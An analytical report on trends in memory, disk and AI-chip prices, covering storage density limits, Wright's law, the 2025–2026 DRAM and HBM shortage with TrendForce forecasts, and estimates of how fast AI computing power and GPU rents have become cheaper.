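A hard disk stores each bit as a tiny magnetised area on a platter. It needs one motor and one circuit board however much data it holds, so fitting more bits on every platter lowers the price per terabyte. The Computer History Museum's *HDD areal density reaches 1 terabit/sq. in* traces recording density from 2,000 bits per square inch in 1956 to a trillion in 2015, an average growth of 41% a year. Density grew 50% a year until 1971, about 25% a year for the next twenty years, and 60% a year after makers introduced more sensitive read heads and thin-film disks.

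If a drive had always cost the same, density growth of 41% a year would have made storage ten times cheaper every 6.7 years. Over the long run, storage prices fell tenfold every 4.6 years, so drives must also have become cheaper or gained capacity in other ways.

The density of hard drives has grown by less than 10% a year since about 2010. A bit measures 803 by 80 nanometres at 10 billion bits per square inch, and 51 by 13 at a trillion (Trantham 2026, *Mass Capacity Storage in an AI Era*). When a bit becomes too small, its magnetisation can flip by itself and corrupt the data. A material that resists flipping would prevent this, but writing to it takes a stronger magnetic field, and the materials available for write heads limit how strong that field can be. Conventional recording had nearly reached its limit by 2023, at about 1.2 trillion bits per square inch. Until then, makers had raised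 capacity mainly by adding platters, which fit more easily in a drive filled with helium. This saves less money than raising density because each extra platter adds to the cost of the drive.

Heat-assisted recording uses a material whose magnetisation resists flipping, and a laser that heats each spot, typically for less than a nanosecond, while the head writes to it. The hot spot is easy to magnetise and becomes stable again when it cools. Engineers at the American company RCA filed a patent on the principle in 1954. According to the Computer History Museum's *Heat assisted magnetic recording (HAMR) finally arrives*, Seagate began its own work in the late 1990s and had samples with customers in 2022. In March 2026 Seagate announced that it was shipping drives of up to 44 terabytes in volume to two large cloud companies (Seagate 2026). The drives hold more than 4 terabytes per platter, and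 Seagate is aiming for 10.

*To Store or To Regenerate?* estimates that storage density grows around 20% a year with heat-assisted recording, about half the historical average. At that rate, Seagate would reach 10 terabytes per platter in about five years. If the price of a drive stayed the same, a terabyte would become 17% cheaper each year, or ten times cheaper in 12.6 years. The paper assumes that the price per terabyte falls only 10% a year, so a tenfold drop would take 22 years. The lower rate is more plausible because the technology has often run late. Seagate had planned a 50-terabyte drive for 2026, but *Seagate to start qualifying record-setting 50TB HDDs in 2027* (Shilov, 2026) reports that customers won't begin testing one until 2027.

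### Experience as an explanation

A different account attributes falling costs to experience. Under Wright's law, which goes back to a 1936 study of aircraft production, the cost of a product falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever made doubles:

cost = *a* × (cumulative output)^*ω*

Here *a* is a constant and *ω* is a negative number that differs between products. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) estimated *ω* for 51 products and technologies. For DRAM it was −0.68, so each doubling of cumulative output cut the cost by 38% (2^−0.68 = 0.62). For hard disks it was −0.911, a fall of 47% per doubling.

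In DRAM data covering 37 years, cumulative output doubled about every 13 months and prices fell 36% a year. When output grows this steadily, Wright's law, which ties price to cumulative output, fits past prices as well as a simple yearly trend does. The long record therefore can't establish whether experience or shrinking components lowered the price.

The two accounts give different predictions if cells stop shrinking while output keeps growing. Suppose cumulative DRAM output doubles every three years from now on. Wright's law then predicts that cost will fall 15% a year, or tenfold in just under 15 years, whether or not the cells get smaller. If cost depends on shrinking the cells instead, the area per bit stays the same, and cost falls only as far as makers can process wafers more cheaply or waste fewer chips, levelling off after the easy savings.

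DRAM prices fell by about 15% a year after 2010. Under Wright's law, slower growth in output could explain the slowdown. But shrinking memory cells was one reason output, counted in bits, used to grow so fast, since each new generation doubled the number of bits on a wafer. Lafond and colleagues also point out that cause and effect may run the other way, with lower prices leading people to buy more.

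The price of a gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory rose between 2023 and 2025, which is harder to reconcile with Wright's law. The law predicts that costs fall as cumulative output grows, and cumulative output can't shrink, so it never predicts a rise. But prices include profit margins, so production costs may not have risen, and two years is a short period over which to test the law.

The best argument for Wright's law is that manufacturers found new methods when the old ones stopped working. Layered flash and heat-assisted recording both came from companies with large markets and good reasons to fund research. On this view, experience keeps lowering costs even though nobody can predict how. But Seagate took about 25 years to turn heat-assisted recording into a product sold in volume. For a seven-year forecast, the limits of techniques already in or near production are a better guide than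 Wright's law.

### Fewer makers and more expensive factories

In the 1990s, the price of a chip factory appeared to double with each three-year generation, according to the essay *The Revolution Yet to Happen*. Memory capacity per chip quadrupled each generation, so a factory that made as many chips as its predecessor cost half as much per bit. A fourfold increase now takes more than ten years. If factory prices had kept doubling every three years, a new factory would cost ten times as much after a decade, or two and a half times as much per bit.

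Few companies can make such investments and survive the years when prices collapse. According to *The Memory Wall*, more than 20 companies made DRAM in the mid-1990s, when the ten largest had 80% of the market. Today the three largest, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, have more than 95%. Newcomers, first from Japan and then from South Korea, had been able to overtake established firms because factories were fairly simple and new generations of them came often. More recently the Chinese company CXMT has entered the market. More than 220 companies have made hard disks since 1956, but Tom's Hardware reports that only Seagate, Toshiba and Western Digital are left.

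Shrinking also used to increase the supply of memory, because makers could re-equip a factory and get more bits from the same number of wafers. DRAM makers now have to build new factories to raise output substantially. When costs were falling by a third every year, the savings offset much of a shortage's effect on prices. They now offset far less, so a shortage of the same size raises prices more.

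## Why did memory prices rise in 2025 and 2026, and when might they fall?

By late 2026, large buyers were paying about six times as much for ordinary DRAM as in the summer of 2025. AI companies wanted more memory than manufacturers could make, and outbid phone and PC makers for it. Forecasters now expect flash to get cheaper during 2027 and DRAM from early 2028, but they badly underestimated the price rise.

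### The rise quarter by quarter

TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, forecasts contract prices every quarter and often reports the outcome. Its "conventional DRAM" figures cover all DRAM except HBM. According to TrendForce's *2Q25 DRAM Revenue Jumps 17.1%* (2025), contract prices for most products began rising again in the second quarter of 2025.

In October 2025, TrendForce raised its forecast for the increase in DRAM contract prices in the last quarter of the year from 8–13% to 18–23% (*Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices*, 2025). Prices actually rose 45–50% (*Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%*, 2026). For the first quarter of 2026, TrendForce first forecast a rise of 55–60%, then raised that to 90–95% (*Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded*, 2026). Prices rose 93–98% that quarter (*Rapid Contract Price Surge Drives 1Q26 DRAM Industry Up 81% QoQ*,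 2026).

| Quarter | Earlier forecast | Later forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 8–13% | 18–23% | 45–50% |
| Q1 2026 | 55–60% | 90–95% | 93–98% |
| Q2 2026 | 58–63% | – | close to forecast, judging by revenue |
| Q3 2026 | 13–18% | – | 13–18% (estimate) |
| Q4 2026 | 10–15% | 10–15% | – |

The forecast for the second quarter of 2026 comes from TrendForce's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* (2026). The best guide to what happened that quarter is DRAM revenue, which rose 59.5% while makers shipped only modestly more bits, according to Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026). The third-quarter estimate is from Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026), and Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026) repeats the fourth-quarter forecast.

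Multiplying the midpoints of the outcomes, or of the forecasts where there is no outcome, gives 1.475 × 1.955 × 1.605 × 1.155 × 1.125 = 6.0. Most of the rise came in the first three quarters, with prices up 4.6-fold by the second quarter of 2026. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports a similar increase for a single product, a two-gigabyte chip of DDR5 (the current generation of ordinary DRAM), which rose 5.5-fold from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026.

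Prices almost tripled over the first two quarters in the table, whereas the earlier forecasts implied a total rise of 74%. TechInsights' *The Ceiling Became the Floor* (2026) notes that prices in the first quarter of 2026 also exceeded the scenario that analysts had modelled as the absolute ceiling.

Flash memory prices also rose. TrendForce forecast increases of 55–60% for the first quarter of 2026 and 70–75% for the second, with much smaller increases after that. According to TechRadar, the price of one standard flash chip had stopped rising by October, after 21 months of increases.

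In August 2026 the computer scientist Daniel Lemire published charts showing memory at the same price per unit as in 2007, according to TechSpot. *RAM Prices in 2027* (Pritchard, 2026) puts the average American price of a 32-gigabyte DDR5 kit at about $675 in late November, or $21 per gigabyte. That is less than the September contract price of the bare chips, $24 per gigabyte, so shops may still have been selling memory they had bought earlier. A return to the prices of the late 2000s reverses nearly two decades of price declines in nominal terms, though the setback is smaller after inflation.

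DDR4 memory now costs more per gigabyte than the newer DDR5. TechRadar reports a record contract price of $27.50 for a one-gigabyte DDR4 chip in October. The largest makers are switching their factories to newer products, so the remaining DDR4 buyers must compete for smaller firms' output.

### Why supply fell short

In the first years of the AI boom, AI companies mainly needed HBM for their AI chips. But answering users' requests also takes ordinary servers, especially when an AI agent runs other software to complete a task, and these servers use standard memory modules. TrendForce found that in late 2025 cloud companies began ordering these modules in all sizes, in addition to the memory for their AI servers. As a result, they competed directly with PC and phone makers for memory.

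At the same time, HBM was taking up more of the factories. TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) compares its share of the silicon wafers used for DRAM with its share of the bits produced:

| Year | HBM's share of wafers | HBM's share of bits | Wafer area per bit, compared with ordinary DRAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18% | 8% | 2.5 times |
| 2026 | 22% | 9% | 2.9 times |
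| 2027 | 30% | 13% | 2.9 times |

The last column follows from the other two. HBM needs more silicon because its dies must leave room for the vertical connections between layers and more of them fail in manufacturing. If makers processed the same number of wafers in 2027 as in 2025, the growth of HBM would leave 15% fewer for ordinary DRAM.

A loss of 15% can lead to a sixfold rise in price because the price depends on how much buyers will pay rather than go without. Suppose, with invented numbers, that memory makers produce 100 units, and that cloud companies will pay up to $10 for each and PC makers up to $3. If the cloud companies want 60 units, the memory makers can sell the other 40 only to PC makers, so the price stays at $3 or below. If the cloud companies want 110, they bid against one another and the price moves towards $10, although output hasn't changed. The real market is less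 extreme, since PC makers still buy memory, but TrendForce describes cloud companies accepting higher prices and other customers following them to keep their supply. TechRadar reports figures from the research firm Counterpoint showing that DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year earlier, while shipments were up only about 4%.

Makers could not respond quickly because a new factory needs a cleanroom, a dust-free production hall that takes years to build and equip. TrendForce expected them to rely in 2026 on moving existing lines to newer manufacturing processes, with only small increases in the number of wafers. Some converted flash lines to the more profitable DRAM, which worsened the flash shortage. In March 2026, TrendForce thought capacity for data-centre flash was unlikely to expand meaningfully before late 2027 or 2028. Makers were also cautious. *Why the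 memory market is still tight* (2026), by the research firm IDC, describes them as deliberately managing their output after the losses of earlier cycles.

Cloud companies have signed supply contracts covering several years, which leaves less memory for other buyers. Many of these contracts also cap the price. Evertiq reports that nearly half of the volume that customers buy is now under such a cap, and TrendForce gives this as one reason for the slower price increases in late 2026. The other is that PC and phone makers are close to the most they can pay. New plants could end the shortage, and according to TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2026) for 1 July, the guaranteed income from long-term contracts helps memory makers pay for them.

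### Why HBM prices lag

Ma and Patterson found that HBM was getting more expensive and DDR4 cheaper before the shortage. In 2026, the price of ordinary DRAM rose sharply, while TrendForce reported that HBM contract prices were declining.

Makers and buyers agree on HBM prices once a year but renegotiate most DRAM prices every quarter. When they set the HBM prices for 2026, three suppliers were competing for orders and buyers had comfortable stocks. The shortage of ordinary DRAM then drove up quarterly prices, but the HBM prices did not change.

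This changed which product earned more per wafer. In the second quarter of 2025, HBM3E, then the leading generation, sold for more than four times the price of DDR5 per bit and needed about 2.5 times as much wafer area, so a wafer of HBM brought in roughly 1.6 times as much money. By the first quarter of 2026, ordinary DRAM prices had almost tripled, enough to reverse that advantage. TrendForce's own estimate, based on die sizes, failure rates and prices, also shows a wafer of DDR5 server memory overtaking a wafer of HBM in that quarter.

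Makers can now threaten to use their wafers for ordinary DRAM, so AI chip companies have to pay more to secure HBM. TrendForce expects HBM contract prices to be several times higher in 2027 than in 2026. It estimates that HBM4, the newest generation, will cost $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). That is $24 to $44 per gigabyte (eight gigabits), so the 384 gigabytes of HBM in Nvidia's planned Rubin Ultra chip would cost between $9,200 and $16,900.

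The top of the range is plausible. Counterpoint puts the average price of all DRAM at $1.90 per gigabit in the third quarter of 2026. HBM uses almost 2.9 times as much wafer area per bit, so it would have to sell for about $5.40 per gigabit to bring in the same revenue per wafer. This excludes the cost of stacking the dies, which would raise the necessary price. If ordinary DRAM gets cheaper before the negotiations end, makers will have a weaker case for such a price.

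Ma and Patterson acknowledge that all memory prices surged in 2026, but they believe HBM will keep getting more expensive relative to ordinary DRAM in the long term because taller stacks of denser dies are hard to make. That is still true, but their price data cover only two or three years, and in 2026 contract timing affected prices more than manufacturing difficulty did.

### Earlier cycles

Memory has gone through shortages and gluts for decades. In the usual cycle, according to IDC, demand surges, prices jump, makers add capacity and prices drop again. The last major peak was in 2018, and TechRadar cites a Counterpoint figure of about $1 per gigabit for server modules at that time. It also quotes a Counterpoint analyst who says DRAM later sold for 20 to 30 cents per gigabit. These figures imply a fall of roughly 70–80%, though the comparison is inexact because server modules tend to cost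 more than average DRAM.

The average price in 2026, $1.90 per gigabit, is nearly double the 2018 peak for server modules. TrendForce expected the quarterly increases of early 2026, about 90% for server memory and more than 100% for PC memory, to be the largest on record. Goldman Sachs thinks 2027 may be the tightest year for DRAM supply in fifteen years, according to the Chinese news report *机构：需求能见度低、供应链转趋保守，2028年DRAM合约价走跌风险升温* (第一财经, 2026).

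DRAM prices began falling fast again after the slow decade to 1995, but disk prices never returned to their old pace of decline after the 2011 floods in Thailand. Because DRAM is now so hard to shrink, lower manufacturing costs are unlikely to bring a catch-up as large as that of the late 1990s, but lower profit margins still could.

### An ordinary cycle or a lasting shift

IDC argues that memory is "no longer a cyclical commodity". It says demand from phones and PCs rises and falls with the seasons and upgrades, while each new AI service adds to a permanent base of computing that the next one builds on. TechInsights also sees this upturn as structurally different, because the growth of HBM shrinks the supply of ordinary DRAM while cloud companies want more of it. According to TechSpot, SK Hynix head Kwak Noh-Jung has predicted that 2027 will be the industry's worst year for shortages and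 that demand will exceed supply beyond 2030. Kwak knows the company's orders better than any outside analyst, but SK Hynix also benefits when customers believe memory will stay scarce, because they then sign longer contracts at higher prices.

On the other reading, high prices are already increasing supply and reducing demand, which will bring prices down. The *DRAM Market Bulletin* for 22 July reports that Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron all have new factories coming into operation, and EconoTimes says most of the capacity planned in China should be available within two years. Meanwhile, shipments of phones and PCs have fallen by about 20%, and PC brands have begun fitting smaller drives in mainstream models. An analyst cited in TechRadar's *Memory prices could start to fall in 2028* even thinks a return to "pre-AI pricing" is possible.

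The two readings are largely compatible. AI companies may keep needing far more memory than before, and prices may still fall once makers have built enough factories to supply it. Manufacturing costs have not risen sixfold, so most of the increase is profit. The operating margin of Nanya, a smaller Taiwanese maker, rose from 6% to 39% in the last quarter of 2025, and Samsung made a record profit of about $80 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Makers could therefore cut prices a long way before losing money.

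They would have less reason to do so if they kept restricting supply together, which is easier when there are few of them. But the three largest makers are losing market share. They had more than 95% of the market in 2024, according to *The Memory Wall*, and Evertiq's figures put their combined share of revenue at 87% in the third quarter of 2026. CXMT, the Chinese newcomer, doubled its revenue between the first and second quarters. Restrictions on exports of technology to China limit how advanced its products can be, according to IDC, but a competitor that can sell everything it makes at these prices still has a strong reason to expand. The established makers risk losing customers if they don't expand too. The evidence therefore suggests that prices will eventually fall, even if the shift in demand is permanent.

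### The outlook in late 2026

On 18 November 2026, TrendForce forecast that conventional DRAM prices would rise another 5–10% in the first quarter of 2027, 3–8% in the second and 0–5% in each of the last two quarters. The midpoints compound to a rise of about 19% over the year. Counterpoint expected prices to stabilise around the middle of 2027.

A week later, TrendForce lowered its forecast for the industry's revenue in 2027, and on 27 November it published two scenarios. The Japanese technology site すまほん!! describes both in *メモリ価格高騰、2027年後半以降終了か？* (2026). In the main scenario, price increases get smaller through 2027, prices may level off in the second half, and contract prices for all DRAM products start falling in the first quarter of 2028. This scenario assumes that growth in server shipments slows in 2028 while makers keep adding supply. In the other, which is pessimistic for makers,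 server companies cut their orders earlier and use up their stocks. Conventional DRAM prices then start falling in the last quarter of 2027 and fall faster in 2028.

TrendForce changed its mind because buyers had become more cautious. Some Chinese cloud companies reduced the amount of server memory they planned to buy outside their long-term contracts. Companies across the supply chain were also reviewing their plans for 2027 and 2028. Their reasons included new American limits on access to advanced chips, the possible effect of the US midterm elections on data-centre construction, and doubts about whether Nvidia would keep helping to finance smaller AI cloud companies.

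Flash prices should fall before DRAM prices. TrendForce expects flash contract prices to stay flat or fall by up to 5% in the first quarter of 2027, then to decline generally from the second quarter. GeekRadar's *Why SSD flash could get cheaper a year before RAM does* (2026) explains that when Chinese cloud companies gave up orders, North American companies quickly bought most of the DRAM, but their extra orders for flash drives were too small to fill the gap. Flash makers can also increase output more easily than DRAM makers. They may produce 25–30% more bits in 2027 than in 2026, while phone and PC makers save money by fitting less storage in each device.

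These dates are uncertain. According to TechRadar, TrendForce still expected DRAM price increases to gain momentum in early 2027 on 6 November, but three weeks later it was forecasting a fall. Its quarterly forecasts had also been far too low in late 2025, even when it made them after the quarter had begun. The prediction that prices will fall is better supported than its timing, since several makers are adding capacity and consumer demand has already weakened.

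If prices first fell in early 2028, they would still be far above their old level. DRAM would have to fall 87%, from $1.90 per gigabit, to reach 25 cents again. That would take just over six years at a steady decline of 28% a year, though a glut like the one after 2018 could speed it up.

Developers who train models may have to wait longer than other buyers for lower prices, because yearly HBM contracts also delay price cuts. Makers and buyers were negotiating 2027 prices by the second quarter of 2026. If they follow the same calendar, they will negotiate 2028 prices in the spring of 2027, when TrendForce expects ordinary DRAM prices to still be rising. A drop in ordinary DRAM prices in 2028 might then not affect HBM prices until the 2029 contracts.

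## How fast has computing power for AI become cheaper?

Judging by chip purchase prices, computing power for AI has become ten times cheaper every six to nine years, depending on the period and on how analysts count an operation. The seven-year rule is therefore a reasonable estimate for AI chips, though it doesn't fit memory prices before or after 2010. But many developers rent their chips, and rents rose by more than a third between October 2025 and March 2026, while new chips continued to offer more computing power for the money.

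### Why computation needs its own price record

Storage is a tiny part of training costs. According to Our World in Data, GPT-3's 175 billion parameters take up about 700 gigabytes. That much flash storage cost just under $50 at average 2025 prices. Storing a thousand copies would cost about $50,000, or 1% of the $4.6 million spent on the model's computation. Computing is the largest expense for AI companies overall. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) puts chips and computing time at 54% to 62% of total spending at the leading companies that provide a breakdown.

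AI chips contain memory too, but on these chips arithmetic has become cheaper much faster than memory. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, collected the specifications of 102 Nvidia data-centre chips released between 2007 and 2025, along with the launch prices they could find. They fitted a steady growth rate to what a dollar bought:

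| What a dollar buys | Yearly gain | Tenfold time |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic | 40.8% | 6.7 years |
| 32-bit arithmetic | 31.3% | 8.5 years |
| Memory capacity | 9.0% | 27 years |
| Memory bandwidth | 7.8% | 31 years |

These rates are in nominal dollars. General inflation averaged about 2.5% a year over the period, so the price of 16-bit arithmetic takes about 6.3 years to fall tenfold in constant dollars.

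The chips' launch prices rose 14.8% a year, but their 16-bit speed rose 62.3% a year, so each operation became cheaper. Chip designers can use extra transistors to add arithmetic units, and they can make those units simpler and faster by using less precise numbers. Neither method makes a memory cell smaller or cheaper. Based on the price of these chips' memory, a tenfold improvement would take about four times as long as it has taken for arithmetic.

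### Estimates from 1946 to 2017

AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) compares several long records. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated in 2008 that the number of instructions per second that a dollar buys grew tenfold every 5.6 years (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 5.9). An instruction is any basic step a processor takes, such as comparing two numbers. For FLOP, the arithmetic that AI training needs, they estimated tenfold growth every 7.7 years (6.5 to 9.2). Their data came from John McCallum, who also compiled the long records of memory and disk prices.

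Processor prices, like memory prices, have fallen unevenly. The economist William Nordhaus found that computing performance per dollar grew 55% a year from 1940 to 2001, but less than 30% a year in the 1960s and 1970s and about 80% a year after 1980, which is fast enough for a tenfold gain in under four years.

By 2017 progress seemed to have slowed sharply. AI Impacts (2017) estimated that the peak 32-bit speed per dollar of graphics chips was growing tenfold every 10 to 16 years. It checked this against archived web pages from PassMark, which publishes test results and prices for computer parts. To exclude suspiciously cheap outliers, AI Impacts took the 95th percentile of performance per dollar among the 50 best-value graphics chips on each page. This figure doubled every 3.7 years, or grew tenfold every 12 years.

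The estimate was probably sound for 32-bit arithmetic on ordinary graphics chips, but AI developers were about to stop relying on that kind of arithmetic. In 2017 Nvidia released the V100, which had new circuits called tensor cores that multiply grids of numbers at once. According to Epoch AI's hardware data, these circuits performed 16-bit arithmetic more than seven times as fast as the chip performed 32-bit arithmetic. A forecast based on the 32-bit trend would not have included this gain.

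MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* covers eighty years with three machines. It estimates the cost of 10²⁶ FLOP, its assumption for a current leading model:

| Machine | Year | Cost of 10²⁶ FLOP, in 2026 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| ENIAC, an early electronic computer | 1946 | $9 billion trillion |
| Titan, a supercomputer | 2012 | $12 billion |
| Rented Nvidia H100 chips | 2026 | $105 million |

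For ENIAC and Titan, the estimate divides the cost of building and powering the machine by the total FLOP it could perform in its working life. ENIAC ran for nine years at about 500 operations a second. For the H100, the estimate uses a rent of $1.50 an hour and a utilisation of 40%. The article puts the fall in cost per FLOP from ENIAC to Titan at 719 trillion-fold, but its dollar figures give about 719 billion-fold.

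From 1946 to 2012, the cost of computing power fell tenfold every 5.6 years, the same rate that Sandberg and Bostrom found for instructions. From 2012 to 2026, it fell tenfold every 6.8 years. These estimates use only three machines, and the second exaggerates the progress because it compares Titan's 64-bit speed with the H100's 16-bit speed. Still, they show no sign that progress slowed to a tenfold drop every 10 to 16 years, as seemed likely in 2017.

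### What chip buyers got from 2023 to 2025

Most of these estimates treat every chip model equally, whether buyers ordered a million or almost none. Epoch AI's 2026 analysis instead weights 24 chips by how much buyers spent on them. They include Nvidia's main products, Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium2 and chips from AMD, Huawei and Cambricon. For each quarter from 2023 to 2025, the calculation is:

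performance per dollar = Σ(speed × units sold) / Σ(price × units sold)

A chip that made up half of that quarter's spending therefore counts for half of the result. "Speed" is the chip's peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number, which makes chips that use different number formats roughly comparable.

Epoch AI estimated a growth rate of 49% a year in constant dollars, or tenfold in 5.8 years, by fitting a steady trend to the twelve quarters. The 90% interval is 36% to 66% a year, so a tenfold increase would take between 4.5 and 7.5 years. A tenfold increase in seven years is within that range, towards the slow end. Epoch AI's dashboard still used the 49% figure in November 2026.

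But growth was far from steady. The table shows averages calculated from Epoch AI's figures for each chip, on a scale where an H100 at its 2025 price scores 1. Blackwell is the Nvidia generation that followed the H100.

| Quarter | Blackwell's share of spending | Average performance per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | 0% | 0.92 |
| Q1 2024 | 0% | 0.94 |
| Q2 2024 | 0% | 0.98 |
| Q4 2024 | 20% | 1.29 |
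| Q1 2025 | 47% | 1.60 |
| Q2 2025 | 60% | 1.96 |
| Q3 2025 | 72% | 2.27 |
| Q4 2025 | 79% | 2.32 |

Until mid-2024, average performance per dollar grew only 6% a year, because buyers spent most of their money on the H100 and its price barely fell. Epoch AI estimates that an H100 cost $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. Average performance per dollar then grew roughly 100% a year as buyers switched to Blackwell. By the end of 2025, Blackwell had most of the market, and the average rose only 2% in the final quarter.

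AI computing power gets cheaper mainly when a better chip arrives, while the price of an existing chip changes little. A trend fitted to three years therefore depends heavily on where those years fall in the cycle of chip releases. Comparing only the first and last quarters in the table gives growth in computing power per dollar of 40% a year, or tenfold in 6.8 years. The fitted line shows faster growth because it gives more weight to the steep climb in between. A seven-year forecast should include several generations of chips, so the timing of any one matters less.

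Some of the rise in the average occurred because a slower chip stopped being sold, not because chips improved. From the start of 2024 Nvidia sold the H20, a chip for the Chinese market that delivered a third as much performance per dollar as an H100. It accounted for about a tenth of all spending from mid-2024 to early 2025. Its sales had stopped by the end of 2025, after the United States tightened its export controls.

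Epoch AI's other estimates are lower. *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) gives a rate at which a tenfold improvement takes 8.8 years. According to Epoch AI's overview of AI chips, performance per dollar has doubled roughly every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, which implies a tenfold improvement in 8.3 years. The 49% figure covers a much shorter period that includes one large jump between hardware generations, so it is weak evidence that progress has permanently accelerated.

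### How number formats change the answer

Computers store each number in a fixed quantity of bits. A 32-bit number is accurate to about seven decimal digits and a 16-bit number to about three. Neural networks tolerate small errors, so developers have moved from 32 bits to 16 and, for some calculations, to 8 or 4. Shorter numbers need smaller circuits and less memory. Halving the number of bits usually doubles a chip's speed.

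According to Epoch AI's hardware data, an H100 has a peak speed of 6.7 × 10¹³ operations per second with ordinary 32-bit numbers and 9.9 × 10¹⁴ with 16-bit numbers on its tensor cores, which is about fifteen times as fast for the same price. Our World in Data's chart of performance per dollar uses the 32-bit speed, so according to its notes it may understate the performance per dollar that training runs get.

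Comparing a long number format on an old chip with a short one on a new chip makes the gain look larger. According to Epoch AI's overview, Nvidia's H100 cost six times as much in 2022 as its P100 did in 2016 but performs 17 times as much computation per dollar, a rate of tenfold every 5.2 years. The 17-fold figure compares the P100's 32-bit speed with the H100's 16-bit speed. With 16-bit numbers on both chips, the gain is about eightfold, or tenfold every seven years, roughly.

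A developer who switched from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers did get 17 times as much useful arithmetic for each dollar. But that switch can happen only once, so forecasts should not assume the gain will repeat. Epoch AI sees little or no room to go below 8 or 4 bits, and a 4-bit number can take only 16 values.

Multiplying speed by the number of bits, as Epoch AI does in its weighted analysis, mostly solves this problem. A chip that runs twice as fast with numbers half as long gets the same score, and one that speeds up by more than that gets a higher score. For example, Del Sozzo and colleagues note that Nvidia's B300, from the later Blackwell Ultra line, is about three times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones.

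This matters because a related chip, the GB300, accounted for more than half of all spending at the end of 2025. Epoch AI scores it about a third higher per dollar than its predecessor, the GB200, although the two have the same peak speed with 16-bit numbers. Developers find 4-bit numbers easier to use for running a finished model than for training one. If the fit is repeated with the GB300 scored by its 16-bit speed, computing power per dollar grows roughly 40% a year instead of 49%, and a tenfold increase takes 6.8 years.

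Manufacturers also advertise a higher speed for "sparse" calculations, in which at least two of every four numbers are zero and the chip can skip them. Del Sozzo and colleagues report a 16-bit growth rate of 40.8%. Counting the sparse speed would raise it to 49.7% and shorten the time for a tenfold gain to 5.7 years. Ordinary training does not have this pattern of zeros, so the lower rate applies to training costs.

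### Peak speed, profit margins and missing costs

All these figures, even those for a single number format, describe a chip's peak speed. A training run reaches that speed only if data arrives fast enough to keep the arithmetic units busy. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that 16-bit speed has grown 32.5% a year relative to memory bandwidth. At that rate, every two and a half years a program has to do twice as much arithmetic with each byte it fetches, or it will use a smaller share of the chip's peak speed.

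Peak speed can also understate progress. Epoch AI's research collection *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. The larger figure accounts for improvements in memory and in communication between chips, which a count of operations leaves out. However, it applies to running finished models, and training makes different demands on the hardware.

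The price in these calculations includes the seller's profit, which varies by seller. Google's TPU v6e scores 5.88 on Epoch AI's scale at the end of 2025, compared with 2.33 for Nvidia's GB300. Part of the gap exists because Google designs the chip itself and pays only its manufacturing partners, whereas Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's margin, which is usually higher than a manufacturer's. Epoch AI warns that this makes Google's and Amazon's chips look better than they would to an outside buyer.

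Changes in profit margins can change the price of computing without any change in technology. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chip costs $10,000 to make and sells for $40,000. If competition forced the price down to $20,000, performance per dollar would double, a gain that takes about two years at the seven-year pace. The seller could not halve the price again without selling at cost. A company that already gets its chips at close to cost has less to gain from stronger competition and depends more on better technology.

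Google has begun selling TPUs to other companies, including the AI developer Anthropic. Epoch AI plans to include what those customers pay in its future TPU price figures. The TPU's score could then drop even if Google's own costs stay the same.

A chip's price also leaves out the rest of the server, the network, the building and the electricity. For an earlier comparison, Epoch AI divided the price of a complete eight-chip Nvidia server by eight, but the weighted analysis counts only the chip or the module that carries it. If the other costs fall more slowly than chip prices, the cost of a working computer will fall more slowly than these figures suggest. The chip itself may also become more expensive to make, because TrendForce expects the price of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), its most expensive component, to be several times higher in 2027.

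### Why rents rose while chips improved

Developers who don't own chips rent them by the hour from cloud companies. The research firm SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 buyers, sellers and cloud companies every month about the price of renting H100. In SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), the price under a one-year contract rises from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, an increase of 38%. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives a longer history, as a range that leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the answers. The last column below shows what 10²⁶ FLOP would cost at the middle of each range, at 40% utilisation:

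| Period | H100 rent per hour, one-year contract | Cost of 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $2.70–3.40 | $214 million |
| Q1 2024 | $2.50–3.10 | $196 million |
| Q4 2024 | $1.90–2.10 | $140 million |
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 | $119 million |
| March 2026 | $2.00–2.70 | $165 million |
| April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 | $168 million |

Until October 2025 the rent fell about 21% a year, a rate at which a tenfold drop takes roughly ten years. Over the whole period to April 2026 it fell only about 8% a year, at which a tenfold drop would take nearly 30 years. MIT FutureTech's $105 million estimate for 2026 is based on a rent near the bottom of the range for late 2025. At the April 2026 rent, the cost would have fallen tenfold every 7.6 years since Titan, instead of every 6.8.

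H100 rental prices kept rising between August and October 2026. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026) tracks the list prices of individual cloud companies. Over those months, Amazon raised its price for reserved H100 capacity from $5.19 to $5.97 an hour, and Runpod, a smaller company, raised its price from $3.29 to $3.99. Nebius, another cloud company, raised its price from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October.

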